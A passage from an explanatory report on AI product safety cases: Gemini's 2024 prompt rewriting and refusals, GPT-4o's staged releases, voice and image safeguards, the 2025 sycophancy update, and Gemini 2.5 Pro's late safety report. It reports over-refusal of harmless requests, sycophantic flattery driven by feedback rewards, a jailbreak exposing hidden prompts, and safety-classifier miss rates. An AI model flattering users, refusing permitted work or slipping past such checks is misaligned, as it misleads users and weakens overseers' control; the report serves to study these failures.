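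The technique works well for "firefighter", since a firefighter can be of any race or gender. It fails when a description implies someone's race or gender without naming it. "A German soldier in 1943" contains no word for race, so a rule that looks only for such words will treat it just like "firefighter". A better rule has to account for what the context implies, which takes some knowledge of history. Gemini could probably have explained in text who the Founding Fathers were, but that knowledge didn't help unless the product used it when preparing the prompt.

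This is how a product can fail even though its image model tests well. Call the user's prompt $x$, the rewriting step $R$ and the image model $M$. Someone testing the model alone checks whether the picture $M(x)$ fits $x$. The user of the product gets something else:

$$\text{picture} = M\big(R(x)\big)$$

If $R(x)$ asks for the wrong thing, a better image model will only draw the wrong thing more faithfully.

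Testing the whole product helps, but an average score can still hide the fault. Suppose 2% of requests for pictures of people concern a particular historical group, and rewriting spoils 60% of those. Then only 1.2% of all pictures of people are wrong, even though most pictures of historical groups are. Rewriting will pass a test of whether "a doctor" produces a good mix of people, so to find the fault, testers need prompts for which a mix would be wrong.

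### One prompt, worked through

According to Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet culture, an X user asked Gemini to make "an image of the people who founded Fairchild semiconductor". Fairchild was an early chip company whose eight founders were all white men.

1. The user sends the request, which mentions neither ethnicity nor gender.
2. Some part of the product adds a demand for varied ethnicities and genders. This step is an inference, since Google did not confirm it.
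3. Gemini declines to make the picture, citing policy restrictions on images of people.
4. Gemini offers a written description instead, which it says will include "the diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned".

The user had mentioned none. The simplest explanation is that the added words reached Gemini as if the user had typed them. This is weak evidence on its own, because chatbots sometimes invent things about their own conversations.

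Better evidence came from Peter Gostev, an AI expert, about two weeks before the pause. According to Maginative, he published a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's restrictions) that made Gemini reveal the text it submitted for image generation. He observed that Google was explicitly adding different ethnicities to users' prompts. The report in the AI Incident Database gives examples of added terms, including "South Asian" and "non-binary", but states only that Gemini "seems to" work this way.

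If Gemini had gone ahead with the Fairchild picture, Imagen 2 would presumably have received a description of a mixed group and drawn that group. The picture would have matched the description but misrepresented Fairchild.

Raghavan said only "tuning", which could cover several methods. Google might have written an instruction telling Gemini to vary the people in its descriptions, or fine-tuned the model until it did so without an instruction. Users would see the same pictures either way, but an instruction is much quicker to correct than a fine-tuned model.

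Prompt rewriting also doesn't explain the refusals. Adding "South Asian" to a prompt shouldn't make an image model refuse it, so the over-refusal probably had a separate cause.

### Bias or mistake

Conservatives in particular accused Google of bias against white people. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* describes the pictures as often downplaying or ignoring white people. The criticism grew when users also found questionable text answers, including one that equated Elon Musk's influence on society with Adolf Hitler's.

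Raghavan replied that Google had not wanted Gemini "to refuse to create images of any particular group" or to produce inaccurate historical pictures. Some journalists found this believable. Albergotti (2024), in *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’*, thought that nobody at Google had set out to have Gemini depict the Pope as a woman, and that the company, in a hurry, had tried to reduce bias and botched it.

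The critics' best evidence is the request for a couple, because a model that was merely too cautious about ethnicity should have refused all four versions. Raghavan did not explain why the refusals fell on one group. Perhaps the safety training contained many examples in which a request for only white people was a sign of racism, and the model learned to refuse anything similar. If so, the model was biased in effect, even though nobody had ordered it to be. Refusal rates for each group would have helped settle the matter, but Google published none.

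Sundar Pichai wrote to staff on 27 February that the responses had offended users and shown bias, which he called "completely unacceptable". He promised structural changes, updated product guidelines, better launch processes, stronger evaluations and red teaming, and technical recommendations. NPR also reviewed the note, as Michigan Public (2024) reported. The note gave no dates or targets, so outsiders had little basis for judging whether Google kept these promises.

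Raghavan was more specific, promising that Google would test extensively before turning pictures of people back on. He also promised that Google would act whenever it identified an issue, but he would not promise an end to embarrassing or offensive results. No developer could honestly promise more about a generative model, but this means users will find some of the faults before Google does.

### The return, paying users first

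A few days after the pause, Demis Hassabis said he hoped to restore the feature within a "few weeks", according to PhoneArena's *Google’s Gemini AI image tool will be up in no time*. It took about six months, which suggests the repair involved more than deleting a sentence from an instruction. But Google was also preparing a new image model, Imagen 3, and may just have waited for it.

At the end of August 2024, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that Gemini would again generate pictures of people. All Gemini users would get Imagen 3, but only Advanced, Business and Enterprise subscribers could make pictures of people, in an early-access version that started in English. Google ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals, any depiction of minors, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. PetaPixel's *Google’s Powerful AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* (2024)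 noted that free users still couldn't generate pictures of people in October.

This was a staged release of a single ability. In February, Google had given the same ability to every user in most countries at once. Subscribers are a smaller group, though not a vetted one, since anyone with a credit card can subscribe. Google said it would listen to their feedback before expanding the release.

The published limits mostly address deception and abuse, such as fake photographs of real people. They would not have prevented the mistakes of February, because an image of racially mixed Nazi soldiers need not include an identifiable person or a child. Google cited technical improvements, better evaluation sets, red-teaming exercises and clear product principles as its measures for accuracy. It did not publish the evaluation sets or the results, so people had to subscribe and test Gemini themselves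 to find out whether it now drew the Founding Fathers correctly.

### People in the Nano Banana models

Google has since moved to a family of image models nicknamed Nano Banana. The original came out in August 2025, Nano Banana Pro that November, and Nano Banana 2 on 26 February 2026 (Raisinghani, 2026, *Nano Banana 2*). A cheaper model in the family, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image, has a model card from June 2026, and Google DeepMind dates the card for Nano Banana 2.1 to October.

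These models build on Gemini itself. Nano Banana Pro, formally Gemini 3 Pro Image, is based on Gemini 3 Pro and accepts pictures as well as text. This should help with history, because the model that draws the Founding Fathers was also trained on text about them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) advertises "historically accurate scenes", but it also lists world knowledge and factuality among the model's remaining limitations. Both statements reappear in the 2026 cards for Nano Banana 2 and Flash-Lite Image.

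A product can still rewrite prompts badly even if its image model has broader knowledge. Developers can reduce the temptation to rewrite prompts by addressing imbalance earlier, in the training data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* describes a similar approach for a video model, which was pre-trained with varied synthetic captions so that it would represent a wide range of concepts more accurately.

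Google has also become less strict about pictures of recognisable people. The original Nano Banana could change a user's photo dramatically while keeping the people in it recognisable, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash upgrades AI image editing with better prompt accuracy*. A year earlier, Google had refused to generate photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals. Editing an existing photo is a different task, though, and many people only want a better picture of themselves.

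Google measures how well the models do this by having human raters compare edited pictures of characters from different models, then converting their choices into Elo scores. On the Pro card, Nano Banana Pro scored 1176 and the original Nano Banana 1075. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means raters would prefer the Pro version about 64% of the time. *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), Google DeepMind's card for Nano Banana 2, reports nearly equal scores for the new model and Pro, at 1049 and 1050. Pro's lower score there comes from a different set of comparisons. Keeping a face consistent makes a model more useful for editing family photos, but also for making convincing fakes.

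The safety sections of the cards give much less detail. Google lists six kinds of harmful content its policies aim to prevent: child sexual abuse material, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit content and bad medical advice. The February 2024 pictures would arguably have broken none of these rules. The cards for Pro and Nano Banana 2, like Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), describe types of evaluation and safeguards, including SFT and safety filters, but they report no violation rate for generated images, no result on how accurately the models depict different groups, and no over-refusal rate.

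Google tests for at least some of this. Google DeepMind's page for Nano Banana 2 mentions red teaming and evaluations on child safety and "representation". Its *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, which covers the model underneath Nano Banana 2, reports a 10.4% change in unjustified refusals compared with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but that result covers only written answers.

Some users still have harmless picture requests refused. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, someone who works in the lingerie and sleepwear industry complained that the product had been blocking ordinary catalogue pictures for weeks, and blamed the image safety filter. One complaint from a business whose pictures are so close to the limit on sexual content can't establish how common the problem is. A published refusal rate for harmless pictures of people, broken down by the kind of person requested, would be far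 more useful and would also cover the fault Raghavan described in 2024.

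## GPT-4o, 2024 to 2025: voice and images released in steps, and an update withdrawn

OpenAI began more cautiously than Google when it first let its chatbot look at pictures. In 2023 it had GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could answer questions about images, and it watched limited groups use the model for six months before a broad release. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes the trial. (A system card is like a model card but also covers the product around the model.)

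The first testers were nearly 200 blind and partially sighted people who used Be My Eyes, which builds tools for visually impaired people. By September the group had grown to 16,000 and was requesting about 25,000 photo descriptions a day. More than a thousand other people tried the model over three months. Testers found that the model made mistakes with complete confidence, such as reading out a menu item that didn't exist. Be My Eyes warned users not to rely on the tool for reading prescriptions, checking for allergens or crossing the street.

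Testers also kept asking what people looked like. OpenAI had trained GPT-4V to refuse to identify a person in a photo, and in tests it refused more than 98% of the time. It also refused most questions about age or race, and questions that a photo can't answer, such as "what job does she have?" These refusals make it harder to identify a stranger from a photo, but they also deny blind people information that sighted people get at a glance. OpenAI was working on a way for Be My Eyes to describe faces without naming anyone, and it left open whether blind users should get special treatment.

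OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse harmful requests that mix text and images by replacing words in harmful prompts with pictures. "How do I kill the people?" became "How do I [photo of a knife] the [photo of people]?" After this training, GPT-4V refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice in OpenAI's tests. Users could also hide a forbidden question in a screenshot, so OpenAI used software to extract text from images and checked that text with its moderation system.

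### Text first, after a hurried week

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The "o" stands for "omni", because a single neural network takes in text, images, audio and video and can produce text, images and speech. Users could send photographs to the version OpenAI released that month, but it produced only text. The new voice and the image generation shown at the launch came later.

Some staff thought even the text release was rushed. The Washington Post reported, in an article that the Sun Journal republished, that OpenAI squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, into one week. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper.

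Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI*, reported that teams had nine days for safety assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day to finish. According to their sources, OpenAI wanted to present GPT-4o before Google showed its new AI features on 14 May.

OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of its preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, told the Post that a week had been enough but was "just not the best way to do it". He said that, as a precaution, OpenAI would have launched an earlier version of GPT-4o that it had already tested if the tests had turned up anything alarming. The company denied that Google's schedule had determined its own.

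The two sides also disagree about GPT-4o's persuasion risk, the risk from its power to change people's views. OpenAI rated this risk medium. A source told Kahn and colleagues that a safety researcher later found it might be high, a level at which OpenAI had promised not to release a model. OpenAI blamed that finding on a flaw in the later tests.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) describes a study in which GPT-4o's political articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but were more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. That put the model just into the medium range for persuasion risk. The card doesn't include the tests that gave higher ratings, so readers can't judge whether OpenAI was right to dismiss them.

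The hurry mostly affected the checks on the nearly finished model, because outside testers had been attacking earlier versions since March. Two independent evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, assessed the model only after the text release, too late to affect the decision to release that version. METR found no significant increase over GPT-4 in the ability to carry out long tasks alone, and Apollo thought GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming against its developers.

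### Four rounds of attacks on the voice

The delay to the voice mode gave OpenAI more time to test it. More than 100 outside red teamers from 29 countries, together speaking 45 languages, tested GPT-4o from early March to late June.

| Phase | Testers | What they tested | Type of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early versions that took in and produced text and audio | Single exchanges |
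| 2 | 30 | Versions with the first safety measures, which also took in images | Single and longer exchanges |
| 3 | 65 | Versions with better safety measures, which also produced images | Longer exchanges |
| 4 | 65 | Nearly final versions in the iPhone app, with audio and video input and spoken replies | Live conversation |

In the early phases, testers could find problems while OpenAI still had time to retrain the model. In the fourth, they tested something close to what customers would get, including live conversation, in which people interrupt and change their minds.

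OpenAI used the testers' findings to build automated tests and, in some cases, new training data. It also converted its existing text tests to speech with Voice Engine, its speech generator, and scored transcripts of GPT-4o's replies. This made it practical to run thousands of spoken tests, but synthetic speech with no background noise is an easy case. OpenAI saw signs that background noise, echoes and interruptions made the safety training less reliable, but it gave no figures.

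On these tests, GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers 95% of the time in text and 93% in speech. It avoided over-refusal 81% of the time in text and 82% in speech. Both the refusals and the over-refusals learned from text had therefore carried over to speech almost completely.

Google had less success with images, since text-only examples failed to protect Gemini against harmful combinations of text and images. Spoken questions differ from these combinations because they contain the same words as typed ones.

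### Keeping GPT-4o to its own voice

Speech also creates risks that text doesn't. A model that can produce any voice could copy someone's from a short recording and help a fraudster impersonate them. In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o imitated the user's voice without being asked.

OpenAI allowed only a few preset voices, which it had created with actors. It post-trained the model on ideal answers that all used the approved voice. OpenAI built a separate classifier that checks the audio as GPT-4o produces it and stops the output if the voice doesn't match. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation.

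The classifier's precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 96% in English and 95% in other languages. Precision would be lower in daily use if real deviations were rarer than in the test. OpenAI didn't give the mix of recordings in its test, but if half were deviations, the classifier wrongly stopped about 4% of the normal ones. At that rate, if one conversation in 1,000 contained a real deviation, it would catch that one and wrongly interrupt about 40 others. OpenAI acknowledged that it was cutting off more conversations than necessary, particularly in languages other than English.

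The next safeguard covered requests to identify the speaker in a recording the user plays. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse if the only clue was the voice, but to answer if the words themselves identified a person. For example, the model should name Abraham Lincoln if a stranger recites "four score and seven years ago", but refuse to name a celebrity who reads out a random sentence.

OpenAI applied a similar distinction to guesses about a speaker's traits. GPT-4o should refuse to judge intelligence, religion or criminal history from a voice. It is allowed to guess an accent if it hedges, because a recording does contain evidence of accent.

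| Test | Early GPT-4o | Released GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to identify someone from their voice | 83% | 98% |
| Answers when identification is acceptable | 70% | 83% |
| Handles questions about personal traits correctly | 60% | 84% |

The improvement is large, but the released model still mishandled about one trait question in six. The score also counts all errors equally, although guessing a stranger's religion from their voice is much worse than stating an accent too confidently.

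OpenAI also checked whether the model treated speakers differently, using 27 English voice samples from people from many countries, and found no variation in refusals. For erotic and violent requests, it ran its existing text filter on a transcript of the user's speech. To avoid reproducing copyrighted songs, it added filters against music and instructed the model not to sing at all during the first trial of the voice mode.

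OpenAI wanted to test the voice feature extensively before releasing it widely, and only a few alpha testers had it in mid-August, according to DailyAI's *GPT-4o system card highlights weird voice assistant risks* (2024). Developers also had to wait, because outside red teamers were still testing GPT-4o in the API that month. In October, OpenAI opened a public beta of live speech to paying developers.

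Testing the API separately made sense because ChatGPT users know they are talking to an AI, but a developer might connect the same voice to a telephone line, where the person answering may not know.

### Pictures from the same model

OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generation on 25 March 2025, more than ten months after announcing the model (Willison, 2025, *Introducing 4o Image Generation*). Willison found it working for paying customers that day. Two days later, ETCentric's *OpenAI Delivers Native GPT-4o Image Generator to ChatGPT* (2025) listed free users as well. In its launch notice, quoted in *Fun with GPT-4o image generation*, OpenAI said that business and education customers and API developers would get it "soon".

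OpenAI's earlier image generator, DALL-E 3, was a separate diffusion model that ChatGPT called when a user wanted a picture. The new generator is part of GPT-4o itself, so it can use the model's knowledge. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports a test for an error that Google's image generator had made a year earlier, showing varied ethnicities in pictures where they would be wrong. For prompts such as "the founding fathers", GPT-4o's pictures matched the expected attributes 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL-E 3.

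The same integration made the generator riskier. It could edit uploaded photographs, imitate real ones and write legible text, which meant that it could alter a picture of a real person or draw instructions for a weapon. OpenAI could block a request at three points:

1. The chat model, GPT-4o, could refuse before it started to make a picture.
2. If it went ahead, classifiers checked the text of the request and any images, and could stop the generator from running.
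3. Once the picture existed, other classifiers looked for child sexual abuse material, and a separate model trained to reason about OpenAI's content rules looked for other violations. The user saw the picture only if it passed.

OpenAI measured how much the chat model's refusals added to the other two checks. It used thousands of prompts from outside red teamers, thousands more that it generated automatically, and a set based on realistic situations. The first figure in each cell of the table is for the checks on prompts and pictures alone, and the second is for all three checks.

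| Source of prompts | Unsafe results | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Outside red teamers | 4.5% → 2.9% | 5.9% → 14.4% |
| Automated red teaming | 3.1% → 2.5% | 10.1% → 17.0% |
| Realistic situations | 7.1% → 6.8% | 0.4% → 0.7% |

On the red teamers' prompts, the chat model's refusals prevented about a third of the remaining unsafe results but more than doubled the over-refusals. Over-refusal stayed below 1% on the realistic prompts, which suggests that the red teamers' harmless requests mostly don't resemble what ordinary people want. If they did, the reduction in unsafe results would be a poor trade for the added over-refusals.

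Surprisingly, the realistic prompts led to more unsafe pictures than the deliberate attacks did. OpenAI drew the prompts from its safety categories, so it may have chosen a difficult mix, and the 6.8% is not the share of all ChatGPT pictures that were unsafe.

### New rules for public figures and children

With DALL-E, OpenAI had tried to block every picture of a public figure. It allowed GPT-4o to draw adult public figures, under the same limits on sexual, violent and hateful content that applied to edited photos of other people. Anyone who didn't want ChatGPT to depict them could ask OpenAI to add them to an opt-out list.

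Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, defended the change in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. She wrote that OpenAI didn't want to decide who was important enough to protect. More generally, it was replacing blanket refusals with rules aimed at real harm. Without clear guidelines, the model had refused requests such as "make this person heavier", and the refusals implied that there was something offensive about being heavy.

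Satirists and historians need pictures of politicians, so a complete ban was too broad. But an opt-out list relies on the people depicted to know it exists and ask to be on it. It also does little for private people, because although GPT-4o can draw a famous politician from a name alone, a user who wants a picture of a classmate will upload a photo.

OpenAI was much stricter about children. At launch, users could not edit realistic photos of children, but they could ask for a realistic picture of an imaginary child if it followed the other rules. Google's August 2024 rules for Gemini had banned any depiction of minors.

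To enforce the editing ban, a classifier sorted uploaded images into three groups: no realistic person, a realistic adult, or a realistic child. A picture with both an adult and a child was meant to count as a child. On a test set of nearly 4,000 images, the classifier recognised 97% of the realistic pictures of children, missing about 33 out of 1,113. One in five of the pictures it labelled as a child showed something else, and it failed to recognise 22% of the adults as adults. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. As a result, some young-looking adults can't edit their own photos, which is a much smaller harm than letting through edited pictures of real children.

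OpenAI also blocked requests to imitate the style of a living artist. It described this as a conservative approach while it learned how artists and others used the tool.

### The update that flattered people

Between GPT-4o's release and spring 2025, OpenAI made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT, each with new post-training. On 24 and 25 April it released another, which made the model sycophantic. The model praised people too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, from the AI newsletter The Batch, reported users' complaints that it had become obsequious.

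OpenAI had tried to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI concluded in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

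As with Gemini's reward model, the result depends on the weights. OpenAI didn't publish its scores or weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are two scores, one from the primary reward and one from users' feedback, with weights that add up to 1. Someone writes that they have quit their job to sell handmade candles and asks what ChatGPT thinks. A candid reply that mentions savings and rent gets 0.9 from the primary reward and 0.4 from users. A reply that calls the plan brave and brilliant gets 0.6 and 0.95. If feedback has a weight of 0.1, the candid reply scores higher, at 0.85 to about 0.64. If it has a weight of 0.5, the flattering reply scores higher, at about 0.78 to 0.65. The order changes at about 0.35, so a developer can add a little feedback without much effect and then find that a little more changes which answer training favours.

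Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also measure how people feel at the time. The candle seller may give the flattering reply a thumbs-up today and regret the decision in six months, but the rating will not reflect that regret. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

### Why the tests didn't stop it

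OpenAI's offline tests, which it runs on fixed sets of prompts before release, generally showed good results, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Its safety tests concentrated on attempts to misuse the model and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health, rather than on ordinary requests such as advice about a business.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. But the test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to the training. That training would tend to improve the model's test results whether or not its advice had improved.

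The best warning came from experienced OpenAI staff, who talk to each new model before launch in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some of them thought this one felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results than to the staff's unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI's decision to release the update is understandable, because a company that cancelled an update whenever a few testers felt uneasy would rarely release one. But it could have delayed the release for a few days while staff read several hundred conversations to work out what was bothering the testers, since flattery is easy to recognise once someone is looking for it.

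By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that there was a problem with the model's behavior. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The quick response limited the damage, but the update had already finished rolling out, and 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

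The company promised several changes to its process:

- Problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception can now block a launch, even if the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the review before release.
- Some updates will first go to users who volunteer for an alpha test.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

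The first promise matters most because it addresses the decision OpenAI got wrong. It is also the hardest for outsiders to check, since they may never learn of a launch that OpenAI cancels because of a tester's doubts.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out that on 15 April, ten days before the rollout finished, OpenAI removed mass manipulation from the severe risks it assesses before release. Persuasion was the only category in which GPT-4o had scored above low. The old tests would probably have missed the flattery, because they measured whether GPT-4o could change people's political opinions, not whether it agreed too readily with the opinions they already had.

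### GPT-4o's retirement and the 2026 image models

The same agreeable manner helps explain why some people fought to keep GPT-4o. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, then restored it for paying subscribers after they protested. Some had become attached to it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI had seen early signs of this in 2024, when a tester told the model, "This is our last day together." In the system card, OpenAI called such remarks apparently harmless but worth studying over longer periods.

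OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that it stayed in the API. One text-only chat version was due to leave the API on 16 February, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. Developers would keep the full GPT-4o and specialised versions that transcribe speech or read text aloud. A model that only reads text aloud needs different safeguards from GPT-4o's live voice, because the developer supplies the words.

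OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026 and Images 2.5 in September. For both, OpenAI still checks requests before generation and pictures afterwards, but separate safety systems now review the requests, so the first check no longer depends on the chat model's refusals. The model that reasons about content rules inspected only finished pictures in 2025. It now also inspects the text and images that go into the generator.

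OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 shows how checks on prompts and images work together. From 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, the standard version generated 685 that broke the rules. The prompt check would have caught 77% of these and the image check 87%. Together they caught 658 and missed 27. If their failures had been independent, they would have missed about 20, so slightly more pictures got past both checks than chance would predict.

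Images 2.0 also has a thinking mode, which reasons and can search the web before it draws. OpenAI trained it to turn a harmful request into a safe picture. In the test, 6.7% of its pictures broke the rules, compared with 22% in the standard mode. But the checks missed a larger share of the thinking mode's rule-breaking pictures, so the final results were almost equal, with 99.2% and 99.1% of attempts ending safely.

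OpenAI also changed its mind about whether an image model could help someone cause a catastrophe. In March 2025 it had run no new tests for this risk on GPT-4o's image generator. For Images 2.0, it tried to generate infographics that would help a beginner make dangerous substances, and a bioweapons expert judged that a few were accurate enough that they might help. OpenAI therefore applied the safeguards it uses for models with high biological capability. Images 2.5 stayed below the high-capability threshold in new tests that required it to write its answers inside a picture, but OpenAI kept the safeguards.

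OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports that 1.09% of difficult prompts led to an unsafe image that passed every check in one of the two new models and 1.41% in the other, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. OpenAI notes that none of these differences is statistically significant. Neither of the 2026 cards gives an over-refusal rate, although OpenAI published one for GPT-4o's images.

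The newer models make more realistic fakes, so OpenAI has also added more provenance marks. Images 2.0 combined signed metadata with an invisible watermark. For Images 2.5, OpenAI uses SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind, in pictures from ChatGPT, the API and its coding tool Codex.

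## Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025: a model released before its safety report

OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card about three months after releasing the model to the public. Google took less time to publish a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it released in March 2025, but critics argued that the company had broken written promises to governments.

Gemini 2.5 Pro takes in text, images, audio and video, produces text, and can reason before it answers. On 25 March, Google released an experimental version in AI Studio and, for paying subscribers, in the Gemini app. The launch post, Google's *Gemini 2.5*, calls it the company's most advanced model for complex tasks. Four days later, Google opened it to free users, saying in a post on X that Android Authority (2025) reproduced that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

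The safety documents took longer. Most of the later dates in this table come from TIME and from Nolan's (2025) *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

| Date in 2025 | What Google did |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Released the experimental model to AI Studio users and paying app subscribers |
| 29 March | Opened it to everyone using the Gemini app |
| 2 April | Told Fortune that a safety report was "forthcoming" |
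| 16 April | Published a short model card |
| 28 April | Expanded the card to 17 pages, with tests for severe risks |
| 9 May | Revised the card to cover an updated model |
| Late June | Published a longer report |

### When Google thought a report was due

Google timed its safety documents according to how it labelled a release. On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no safety report because the release was "experimental". According to TIME, she described experimental releases as a limited way to collect feedback and improve a model. She said Google would publish a model card at the production launch, covering tests it had already run.

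The card came a little sooner. In April, Google moved the model to "public preview" for developers and raised their usage limits, according to Google's *The latest AI news we announced in April*. The card of 16 April has "Preview" in its title. Google promised a detailed technical report only after general availability, and only once for each family of models. In effect, an experimental model came with no safety document, and a preview came with only a card.

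Waiting to publish a model card can be sensible while a developer is still changing the model, because test results may be out of date within weeks, but a developer can also update a published card, as Google did twice in less than a month. Waiting also makes more sense when few people have access. OpenAI had tried out GPT-4V on limited groups, whereas Google gave its experimental model to hundreds of millions of free users. The "experimental" label indicated that the model might change but didn't restrict access.

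### The promises and the complaints

In July 2023, Google and other companies made voluntary commitments to the US government. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should cover safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on fairness and bias, the results of adversarial testing, and, as far as it is responsible to disclose them, dangerous capabilities.

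Google made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, commit companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations" and suitable uses. Companies also agreed to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks.

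The first complaints came within days of the launch. *Google breaks its promises*, an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and noted that Google's announcement never mentioned safety. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people make biological weapons. The newsletter asked whether Gemini, if it was better than those models, was also more dangerous, but nobody outside Google could tell. It argued that transparency is the only way to enforce good practice while companies regulate themselves.

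The dispute continued after Google published the card. Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager documentation" and saw "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". Google replied that any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

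In August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. They called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Des Browne, a former defence secretary, warned that if leading companies treated such commitments as optional, they could set off a dangerous race to deploy more powerful AI without proper safeguards.

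The signatories asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers and say when they tested the model. The first request is the most useful because it would stop a company from delaying a report by calling a public release something other than a deployment.

### What the wording required

The best defence of Google's reply is that neither promise sets a deadline. On a narrow reading, a company that publishes a report three weeks or even three months late has still published it.

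The purpose of the promises, however, suggests that a safety report should be available by the time a model is released. The introduction to the White House text describes a duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public", and it treats publishing test results as part of that duty. A report that comes out a month after release is too late to help people who already use the model decide whether to start.

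The US promise covers only models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so Google might also have argued that it didn't apply to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did not win every comparison. In Google's own results, Gemini solved 63.8% of one set of programming tasks, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 70.3%. But this argument would have been awkward because Google advertised its model as leading on common coding, mathematics and science benchmarks. The Seoul text also covers models that only match the most advanced ones. Neither text makes an exception for experimental releases.

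The first card's contents are harder to defend than its late publication. It included no results on dangerous capabilities and almost no findings from adversarial testing. Google added severe-risk results later, but neither the April card nor the May revision discusses fairness and bias, which the White House text specifically requires.

Google was also slow to explain who had tested the model. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reports that in April the company did not answer questions about whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated it. Google told TIME only in August that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute and with outside experts, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Under the Seoul text, a company may involve no outsiders, but it is expected to give an explanation. Google took five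 months to give one, and this delay is the complaint that best fits the text's wording.

Other companies also published little safety information, or published it late. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool and decided not to publish one for GPT-4.1, saying the model wasn't a frontier model. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's. This makes Bankston's worry about a race to the bottom more credible, since each company could point to another that had done no better.

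### Whether the tests came first

Google's main defence was that it had tested the model before releasing it. On 2 April, it told Fortune that it had completed "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", two of the kinds of testing it had used for Gemini 1.0. In the statement, Google did not mention tests for severe risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks.

Bankston offered two explanations for their absence from the first card. Google might not have finished its safety tests, or it might have adopted a policy of withholding results until all its users had the model. The second explanation doesn't fit the facts well, because everyone using the Gemini app already had access. Doshi's account, that documentation depended on the production launch, fits better.

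Google's documents leave unclear when it ran the severe-risk tests. The 16 April version of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) lists them among the evaluations that took place "prior to release". The 9 May revision, also titled *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), omits that phrase and instead explains that results from the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had given Google confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical capability level.

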